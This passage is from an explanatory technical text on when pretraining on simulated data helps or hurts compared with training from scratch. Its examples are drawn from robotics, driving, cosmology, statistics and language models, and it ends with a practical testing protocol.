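Robots can learn some skills without any real training data, and walking is the best-known example. In 2020, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues used a controller trained only in simulation to walk a four-legged robot across mud, snow and rubble.

All three gaps are narrower for walking than for pushing a block. The controller can rely on joint angles, the direction of gravity and perhaps a height map of the ground, so lighting and colour hardly matter. It learns by trial and error in the simulator, so there are no demonstrators whose habits could differ. The physics gap remains, but much of it can be described by a few numbers that domain randomization can vary. For a typical walking robot, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Distillation*, varied ground friction from 0.2 to 1.2, body mass by −1 to +3 kg and joint stiffness by up to 10%. The robot also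 corrects its movements many times a second, so it may recover from small errors before they accumulate.

Grasping can work zero-shot for a different reason. In *Real2Render2Real*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2025) generated training data without simulating forces. They scanned real objects with a phone, filmed a person performing the task once, and had a program render a robot doing it from many starting positions. In these images the object follows the gripper along the planned path. This is a reasonable approximation once the robot has a firm grip, so leaving out the physics does little harm.

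The table gives average success rates for two policies tested on five tasks with a two-armed robot. Each rate is based on 75 attempts. The Diffusion Policy started from random weights, while π₀-FAST had already been trained on data from other robots.

| Training data | Diffusion Policy | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| 150 real demonstrations | 65% | 69% |
| 150 rendered demonstrations | 39% | 15% |
| 1,000 rendered demonstrations | 68% | 79% |

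Each real demonstration helped much more than a rendered one, but one graphics card could produce rendered demonstrations 27 times as fast as a person could give real ones. Differences of a few points in the table could be chance, so the results support rough parity between 1,000 rendered and 150 real demonstrations. The comparison also favours simulation in one respect, because the scans already make the rendered data look much like the target.

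Yu and colleagues also mixed real and rendered data for one task, putting a mug on a coffee maker. Diffusion Policy scored 40% with real data, 53% with rendered data and 87% with both. π₀-FAST did not benefit from the mixture, scoring 73% with real data, 80% with rendered data and 73% with both. Yu and colleagues suspect that its fine-tuning method, which trained only small added layers, limited what it could learn from the mixture.

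The method doesn't cover pushing, sliding or soft objects. In those tasks the object's movement depends on friction and contact, so a renderer that moves it along a fixed path would train the policy on incorrect motion.

### Retraining only the physics

Levy and colleagues chose two surfaces to make zero-shot walking fail. One was a slope covered in Teflon. They also wrapped the robot's feet in slippery plastic, so the friction was probably below the simulated range. The other surface was memory foam, which the simulator didn't model.

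Their robot plans with a world model, a network that predicts the results of possible actions. An encoder E compresses each observation o into 64 numbers, z. A dynamics model predicts how z will change under a sequence of actions, and two further parts predict the reward r at each step and the value v of the final state. The planner tries hundreds of sequences and favours those with a high score,

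score = Σ_{s=0}^{T−1} γ^s · r_s + γ^T · v_T

where γ is slightly below 1 and T is 25 steps, or half a second. The simulator supplies the rewards and values for pretraining, since it always has the robot's exact state.

On the real robot, Levy and colleagues froze everything except the dynamics model and trained that part to reduce

‖ẑ_(t+1) − E(o_(t+1))‖²

where ẑ is its prediction. This needs no human labels or measured rewards, because the robot's next observation supplies the correct answer. They repeated the process with new attempts until they had about 36 minutes of data on the slope and 32 on the foam.

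| Surface | World model, zero-shot | Imitation policy, zero-shot | World model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery slope | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Foam | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Before fine-tuning, the dynamics model predicted that a foot would hold on the Teflon. Afterwards it predicted the slip, and the planner chose different steps. The model's prediction error on a recorded walk that it hadn't trained on fell from 0.076 to 0.019.

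The researchers argue that the frozen parts transfer because they only need to rank states correctly. In their peg-insertion task, a state with the peg near the hole should score higher than one with the peg on the floor, whatever the friction. This is close to the structure hypothesis, with the ordering of states as the structure and the exact returns as the levels. The simulator was wrong about the relation between an action and its result, so that relation had to be learned again.

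The fine-tuning method matters a great deal here. Two standard methods adjusted the imitation policy itself by trial and error, using the same amount of real data. On the slope, successes fell from 3 to 0 in 15 attempts with both methods. On the foam, the robot succeeded in 6 of 15 attempts with one method, while the other made it so unstable that the researchers stopped testing it. In a separate test, unfreezing the encoder made the world model fail completely because it changed the meaning of the numbers passed to the frozen reward and value models.

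The simulated data also had to be varied. In simulated tests of the peg task, a model pretrained on a mix of skilled, clumsy and deliberately disturbed movements succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 10% for a model pretrained on the same amount of data from the skilled controller alone. A planner has to recognise bad actions as well as good ones, and skilled demonstrations contain few bad ones.

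The experiments don't include a world model trained from scratch on the same half-hour of real walking, so we can't calculate a gain in sample efficiency. Levy and colleagues also note that the frozen parts can limit further progress if they stop distinguishing good attempts from very good ones.

### A simulator-trained driver on real roads

Driving has a wide appearance gap because the network has to interpret whole streets. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, from November 2026, also adapts its simulator-trained network, TransFuser, to real streets. When the researchers darkened or compressed real images from four cities, the simulator-trained network changed its planned path 1.5 to 4.9 times as much as the copy trained on real data. The tenfold difference mentioned earlier was in how much each plan differed from the previous frame's plan.

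The researchers then fine-tuned the simulator-trained network on 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 frames from the target city, training it to copy the human driver. With 20,000 frames, its average distance from the driver's path fell from 8.0 to 1.4 metres. Fine-tuning also closed 75% of the gap in stability between frames.

Fine-tuning on 1,000 frames, the smallest amount, also made the network 2.4 times as sensitive to darkened images and 3.4 times as sensitive to compressed ones as it had been before. This happened in every city. Fitting the last layer first, a known remedy for fine-tuning that distorts good features, didn't prevent it. Measuring only the distance from the driver's path would not have revealed the problem.

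Another driving model, ReCogDrive, showed no such rise. After fine-tuning on 20,000 frames, its responses on the three measures had fallen to between 33% and 55% of their original size. But part of this apparent robustness came from relying less on the camera image. When the researchers replaced the image with plain grey, the model's plan changed less than it had before fine-tuning. ReCogDrive also differs from TransFuser in design, and the researchers trained only its added layers and output part, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference prevented the rise.

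The original gap also didn't appear in every design. UniAD was the other design with two published copies, and those copies differed by a factor of only 1.13 on the one usable measure.

Zero-shot transfer may be easier when the input contains no images. *VISTA-DZ* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used a car's speed, acceleration and distance from the line to predict whether a driver approaching a yellow light would stop. The data came from 961 approaches in a driving simulator and 172 on a real road. Training on the simulator data alone was feasible, but training on both gave the most reliable predictions for real drivers.

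Fine-tuning can't fix every difference between a simulator and a car. A network can't learn to react to traffic outside its cameras' view, and more training data won't make a slow network run faster. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* gave the model SimLingo a half-second deadline in closed-loop CARLA tests, where the car's own actions determine what it meets next. Whenever the model missed the deadline, the car repeated its last command, and it collided on 80% to 90% of routes. A simulator that pauses until the network produces a command would hide this problem.

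Even a repair that works on recorded images can fail once errors accumulate during driving. The researchers also drove a full-size car along a 143-metre route with LTF, a camera-only relative of TransFuser. The published model completed all five trips. Its error on held-out recordings fell after fine-tuning on 2,667 local examples, and neither warning measure detected a problem. But the car drifted out of its lane in both test drives with the fine-tuned model.

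## When training from scratch is the better choice

Several pretrained networks performed better than controls trained from scratch when real data were scarce, but worse when real data were plentiful. The same reversal occurs in one of the simplest problems in statistics, where one can calculate exactly when it happens.

### Estimating one number from two sources

Suppose an engineer wants to know the average load on a bridge. She has N real measurements with variance σ², and a simulator whose answer is off by δ. If she gives the simulated value a weight of w and the average of the measurements a weight of 1 − w, the expected squared error is

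error = w²δ² + (1 − w)² · σ²/N

The first term is the simulator's bias, which more measurements don't reduce. The second is the random error in the measurements. Ignoring the simulator (w = 0) gives an error of σ²/N, which corresponds to training from scratch. Simulation therefore helps only while

N < σ²(2 − w) / (wδ²)

The table shows the error for σ = 1 and δ = 0.2. A weight of 1 corresponds to zero-shot use.

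| Real measurements | Real data only | w = 1 | w = 0.5 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1000 | 0.0400 | 0.0350 | 0.0286 (w = 0.71) |
| 25 | 0.0400 | 0.0400 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 (w = 0.50) |
| 75 | 0.0133 | 0.0400 | 0.0133 | 0.0100 (w = 0.25) |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0400 | 0.0106 | 0.0024 (w = 0.06) |

Zero-shot use performs as well as training from scratch at 25 measurements, and equal weighting does at 75. Beyond those points, using the simulator makes results worse, as it did for the zero-shot forecasters with full histories.

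In a neural network, the fine-tuning settings have a similar effect to w. The more steps the network takes and the larger they are, the more the real data outweighs what it learned from the simulator. An engineer who uses the same settings at every data size is roughly fixing w, and should expect pretraining to switch between helping and hurting at some data size.

The best weight is σ²/(σ² + Nδ²), which shrinks as N grows and gives an error of

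σ² / (N + σ²/δ²)

This is the error she would get from N + 25 real measurements, so the simulated value helps as much as 25 more real measurements, however many she already has. It never does harm, but the sample-efficiency gain falls from 3.5 at 10 measurements to 1.06 at 400, similar to how the gains for airfoils shrank.

The best weight depends on δ. The obvious estimate of δ is the difference between the simulated value and the average of the measurements, but that average has a random error of σ/√N, which is larger than δ until N reaches 25. The engineer therefore can't tell how wrong the simulator is when measurements are few, which is when the simulator is most useful.

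### Choosing the weight from data

The problem gets easier when there are several numbers to estimate. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, connect it to Stein's paradox, a result about estimating several averages at once. With three or more averages and normally distributed noise, a weight chosen from the data can give a lower expected total error than using the real data alone, even if the second source is unrelated. One explanation is that the overall distance between the sources combines many comparisons, so it is easier to estimate than any single δ.

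Chen, Owen and Shi (2013), in *Data enriched linear regression*, proved a similar result for fitting linear models to a small reliable sample and a large biased one. With at least five coefficients and enough data to estimate the noise, using only the small sample is never the best policy, however large the bias. In their simulations of estimating a single number, using only the small sample was best when the bias was large.

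These theorems don't cover neural networks, so the practical substitute is to try several mixing weights and compare the results on held-out real data. Jain and colleagues did this with film reviews, photographs and cancer records, using a second real dataset in place of simulated data each time. With a well-chosen weight, the mixture generally did better than either source alone, while simply pooling the data could do worse as the second source grew.

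They also propose a formula for predicting the result. Let E_r(N) be the error after training on N real examples, E_s(m) the error on real data after training on m examples from the other source, and E_s(∞) the floor that E_s approaches, all measured above the lowest achievable error. Then

error ≈ w² · E_s(∞) + [w² · (E_s(m) − E_s(∞))^(1/β) + (1 − w)² · E_r(N)^(1/β)]^β

where β describes how fast the error falls with more data. With β = 1 and unlimited simulated data, this is the formula for the bridge. An engineer can fit the two learning curves separately, then calculate the best weight without training on every mixture. The formula applies to co-training, and nobody has shown that it also describes pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

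### A correct slope and a wrong level

Now suppose the engineer wants to predict the load y from the temperature x, using a line y = a + bx. The simulator has the slope b exactly right but the level a wrong by δ. Measure x from its average, so that the errors in a and b are independent. Over temperatures like those in the data, the average squared errors are then

- trained from scratch: 2σ²/N, half from the level and half from the slope
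- zero-shot: δ²
- simulated slope, level learned from real data: σ²/N

With the same σ and δ as before, zero-shot use is best below 25 measurements. Relearning the level from so little data replaces a small bias with a larger random error, which may be why fine-tuning on very short histories made the forecasters worse. Above 25 measurements, it is best to keep the slope and relearn the level. Zero-shot use has a larger error than training from scratch above 50 measurements, but keeping the slope gives half the error of training from scratch however much data there is. With nine correct slopes and one wrong level, keeping the slopes would give a tenth of the error.

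The advantage is permanent only if the simulated slope is exactly right. If the slope is off by 0.02 and x has a variance of 1, the error gains a fixed term of 0.0004, and the simulated slope stops helping at 2,500 measurements. An approximately correct structure can therefore keep helping long after the simulated levels have started to hurt, but with enough measurements it stops helping too.

The algebra works equally well for a simulator with the right level and the wrong slope, so the structure hypothesis rests on an observation about simulators rather than on statistics. Their designers usually know the rules of a system better than its typical values. The engineer must also limit relearning to the part that is wrong. Chen and colleagues' method can do this because it pulls the slopes of the two datasets together while letting their levels differ. Full fine-tuning changes all of a network's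 weights at once, and the convolutional networks for option prices did better when trained from scratch, even though pretraining had apparently produced smoother surfaces.

### The domain-adaptation bound

The best-known general theory of such problems comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns yes-or-no classification. Let H be the set of classifiers that the training method can produce. For every classifier h in H,

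R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

where R_T and R_S are its error rates on real and simulated data. The full version adds a term for estimating d from limited samples.

The distance d compares only the inputs. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on simulated inputs and how often they disagree on real ones. If d is small, no classifier in H can do well on the simulated inputs and badly on the real ones merely because the inputs differ.

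The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in H can reach on the two datasets. It is large when the simulator's labels are wrong, because then no classifier can fit both datasets well. Roughly, d measures covariate shift and λ measures concept shift.

The bound is rarely enough to decide a practical case. Estimating λ requires labelled real data, and as Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough of it wouldn't need the simulator. In their test on product reviews, they assumed λ was negligible. They also couldn't compute d, so they estimated it from the accuracy of a classifier trained to distinguish the two sources, a method that can underestimate d but not overestimate it.

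The bound is also usually too loose to be useful. If some classifier in H can recognise simulated images with 95% accuracy, ½d is at least 0.90, so the bound guarantees only that the error rate is below some figure above 90%, while random guessing on a yes-or-no question has an expected error rate of 50%. Classifiers often separate simulated from real data this well by detecting harmless differences in texture. An upper limit on the error also can't show that training from scratch would be better.

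Ben-David and colleagues derived a second bound for mixtures of real and simulated data. Once the number of real examples exceeds D/A², the bound is lowest when simulated data gets zero weight, even if the supply of it is unlimited. Here D measures the flexibility of the classifier, and A is ½d + λ plus the sampling term. For a linear classifier with 1,600 inputs and A = 0.715, values close to those in their experiments, the threshold is about 3,130 real examples.

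In the bridge example, by contrast, the best weight never reaches zero. The bound adds bias in proportion to the simulator's weight, but the squared error adds it in proportion to the weight squared, so a very small weight adds almost no error from bias. In practice the two formulas mostly agree. With 400 measurements, the best weight reduces the error by only 6%, and an engineer who has to guess the weight could easily lose more than that.

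### Overlap between the old and new rules

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, solved a simplified case exactly, and unlike the bound, their result compares pretraining directly with training from scratch. They studied networks whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The inputs have the same distribution in both datasets, but the correct weights differ by an angle θ. If γ is the number of real examples divided by the number of inputs, full fine-tuning changes the error by

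error from scratch − error after fine-tuning = (1 − γ)(2 cos θ − 1) for γ ≤ 1, and 0 for γ > 1

Pretraining helps if the angle is below 60° and hurts if it is above. Either way, the effect is largest with the least real data and disappears once there are more real examples than inputs, because the real data then determine a single best solution.

Training only the last layer can fail for a different reason. The frozen part of the network can represent only the old rule, which leaves an error of sin²θ that more data cannot remove. With θ = 30° and noise of 0.2, this method does worse than training from scratch once γ exceeds about 1.16, although full fine-tuning is never worse than training from scratch at that angle. The theory also proves that standard measures of distance between datasets can fail to predict whether pretraining will beat training from scratch.

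### An old theory that misleads

*Features are fate* describes linear networks, but *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model* (Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues, 2025), a cosmology study, found similar harm in ordinary ones. The researchers trained networks to infer the properties of a simulated universe from its power spectrum, which records how unevenly matter is spread at each scale. They pretrained on up to 22,000 simulations of the standard cosmological model, then fine-tuned on simulations with new physics, such as neutrinos with mass. Because the target data were also simulated, the study tests transfer to a different theory, not to real measurements.

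With the ordinary power spectrum, pretraining reduced the number of neutrino simulations needed for a given total error by almost a factor of ten. With a modified spectrum that is more sensitive to neutrinos, pretraining still lowered the total error, but it raised the error on the neutrino mass and on σ₈, a measure of how strongly matter clumps together. These increases are negative transfer in the strict sense, and they can't be seen from the total error alone.

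The likely cause is that massive neutrinos and a lower σ₈ both reduce clumping at small scales. In the standard simulations, where neutrinos have no mass, weak small-scale clumping was good evidence of a low σ₈. Once neutrinos had mass, it could indicate either one, so the network had to unlearn its earlier rule. The harm was greatest with few neutrino simulations, as in the linear theory when the angle is large.

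Krishnaraj and colleagues examined which parts of the spectrum the networks relied on. After fine-tuning on 50 neutrino simulations, the effect of small-scale clumping on the estimate of σ₈ reversed sign. This fits their explanation, but they didn't examine a network trained from scratch on the same 50 simulations, so the reversal could reflect what any network would learn from neutrino data.

The best network design had a spare output that went unused in pretraining and was later used for the neutrino mass. Networks without the spare output did worse when there were many target simulations. Freezing the pretrained network and training a new one on its features did worst. With this approach, even the total error was higher than the control's.

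The problem in this case was that structure did carry over. The link between small-scale clumping and σ₈ is the same kind of relation as convexity or a daily cycle. It holds across the standard simulations, but it is useful only if it also holds in the target data.

### Weights that adapt badly

In the linear theory, enough real data always erases the effect of pretraining when the whole network is fine-tuned. Real networks don't always behave this way. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained language models on English text and fine-tuned them on Python code. They measured how much extra Python a from-scratch model would have needed to match the result:

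extra data = k · D^0.18 · M^0.38

where D is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, M is the number of weights and k is a constant. Ten times more Python raised the value of the text by a factor of only 1.5, so pretraining was worth a nearly fixed amount of data, as in the bridge example.

This formula held only when Python was scarce. When Python was plentiful, the smallest models did better when trained from scratch. The pretrained ones never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of that size could use. Hernandez and colleagues called this ossification, as if pretraining had hardened the weights. However, they hadn't tuned the fine-tuning settings, and they acknowledged that doing so might have removed the effect. They also suspected that large models might behave differently.

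More recent evidence suggests that pretrained weights can be too fragile rather than too rigid. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of a one-billion-parameter language model, taken from different points in its pretraining, to follow instructions. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse after fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before. They tuned the learning rate separately for each copy, so a poorly chosen shared rate can't explain the result.

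In smaller models, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so beyond some point its damage outweighs the gain from extra pretraining, and the fine-tuned model gets worse. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues compared long pretraining with shorter pretraining, not with no pretraining, so their result doesn't support training from scratch. Both studies also used text and code written by people. The closest parallel for simulated data is that too much training on artificial list-processing tasks made small language models transfer less well. It makes sense to save several copies of the model during pretraining and fine-tune more than one, because the copy that best imitates the simulator may not be the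 best starting point.

### Missing conditions and biased data

Average error on familiar data can also understate how much pretraining helps. The earlier example used a line to predict load from temperature, with 100 measurements and σ = 1. At a temperature five standard deviations from the average, a line fitted from scratch has a squared error of about 0.26, because the effect of any error in the slope grows with distance from the average. With the correct slope from the simulator, the squared error is 0.01.

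Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, found a general pattern of this kind. Pretraining can help a model with conditions missing from the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't correct a bias in those data. They proved it for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. After fine-tuning until the loss stops falling, the weights are

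final weights = part fixed by the fine-tuning data + part of the initial weights that those data can't affect

If every fine-tuning photograph was taken in daylight, the photographs don't determine how the model responds to darkness, so that response comes from pretraining. But if 90% of the cats were photographed indoors and 90% of the dogs outdoors, the fine-tuning data determine how much the model relies on the background, regardless of pretraining.

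One study tested pretraining on altered versions of ImageNet. Pretraining helped when the test images were upside down or had a tint that was absent from the fine-tuning data. It gave almost no benefit when the tint had been a misleading clue to the class during fine-tuning, or when only the class frequencies changed. The benefit was measured against from-scratch models with the same accuracy on ordinary images, so a pretrained model's higher overall accuracy did not count as a benefit.

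Fixing the fine-tuning data worked much better. In a large collection of celebrity portraits, 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond, so models learn to use gender as a clue to hair colour. Cohen-Wang and colleagues paired 32 portraits of women with copies edited to change the hair colour. Fine-tuning on these 64 images made a pretrained model more robust than fine-tuning on the whole collection. Models trained from scratch needed many more such images to reach similar accuracy.

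*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) complicates the rule a little, reporting that models trained from scratch relied on misleading clues more than fine-tuned models did. This may be compatible with the earlier finding, since a pretrained model could make fewer such mistakes just because it is more accurate overall.

The pretraining data in these experiments were real images, but the argument should also apply to simulated data. A simulator can supply examples of night driving or a rare type of flow that nobody has measured, but pretraining on simulated data can't correct the bias in a bank's loan records if the network is then fine-tuned on those records until they outweigh everything else. Co-training might do better because the simulated examples stay in the loss, but only if the simulator doesn't have the same bias.

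### Testing whether to keep the simulator

An engineer with some real data can find out whether pretraining helps by training a few models. They should all be tested on the same real data, from groups or dates absent from training.

| Model | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| From scratch, with its own tuned settings | The basic comparison |
| From scratch, ending with the small steps used in fine-tuning | Separates the effect of pretraining from that of slow training |
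| Pretrained, zero-shot | Shows whether fine-tuning itself does damage |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | The method under test |
| Pretrained on scrambled simulated data, then fine-tuned | Separates structure from better starting weights |
| Best conventional method | Shows whether either network is worth using |

The control should be regularised to discourage overfitting. When Tahir and colleagues trained only the last layer, pretraining on a completely unrelated rule sometimes appeared to help, because the control had overfitted badly. The benefit disappeared when they regularised the control.

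A comparison of fine-tuning a simulator-pretrained model with training from scratch should use at least four amounts of real data, each about four times the last. With 10,000 examples, these could be 150, 600, 2,500 and 10,000. If fine-tuning does better at the largest amount, the simulator is still useful. If it does better only at smaller amounts, the sizes in between show where training from scratch becomes the better choice. If fine-tuning does worse only at the smallest amount, that isn't a reason to abandon pretraining, since a misleading rule learned from the simulator does the most harm there and more real data may correct it.

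Small samples need several random draws. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) adapted a model trained on hospital ultrasound images to a cheap handheld probe, with five draws at each sample size. Fine-tuning on two images made the model significantly worse. Across the range of sizes, the spread between draws fell from 12.87 to 5.72 mm. Every run used 600 training steps regardless of sample size, and a fixed setting like this makes the effect likely to change sign. The fine-tuned model and the control should get the same draws, so that an easy sample doesn't favour one of them. Pretraining also needs at least two runs, because random variation in a pretraining run affects every model that starts from it.

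The ultrasound study also shows why accurate reference measurements matter. The unmodified model differed from the hospital records by 17.06 mm on average, but careful tracings of the images also differed from those records, by 10.44 mm. A better model could therefore reduce the error by at most about 6.6 mm, and the best fine-tuned model achieved about a fifth of that reduction.

Besides the average error, the engineer should record

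- the error for each output, since a good total hid the harm in the cosmology study
- the accuracy on the worst group, such as a region or hospital
- the share of very large errors, which in the ultrasound study fell from 7.8% to 3.3% with more fine-tuning images
- how often and how badly the predictions break known rules
- the error under conditions missing from the real training data, and on slightly darkened or noisy inputs.

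If the fine-tuned model isn't good enough, the scaling law of Mikami and colleagues can help you decide whether to generate more simulated data. If the fitted error floor is above the acceptable level, or the error falls too slowly to reach that level, it makes more sense to change the simulator or collect real data.

It makes sense to stop pretraining on the simulator once the control matches the fine-tuned model when both use all the real data, across repeated runs and on the measures that matter for the task. Until then, the decision depends on cost. The amount of real data that pretraining replaces is the number of examples the control needs minus N. When N is 10,000, a gain of 1.2 saves 2,000 examples. That saving may be worth far more than the simulator costs if each example takes a week of laboratory work, and far less if each is a photograph. The comparison is worth repeating whenever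 the real dataset has doubled.
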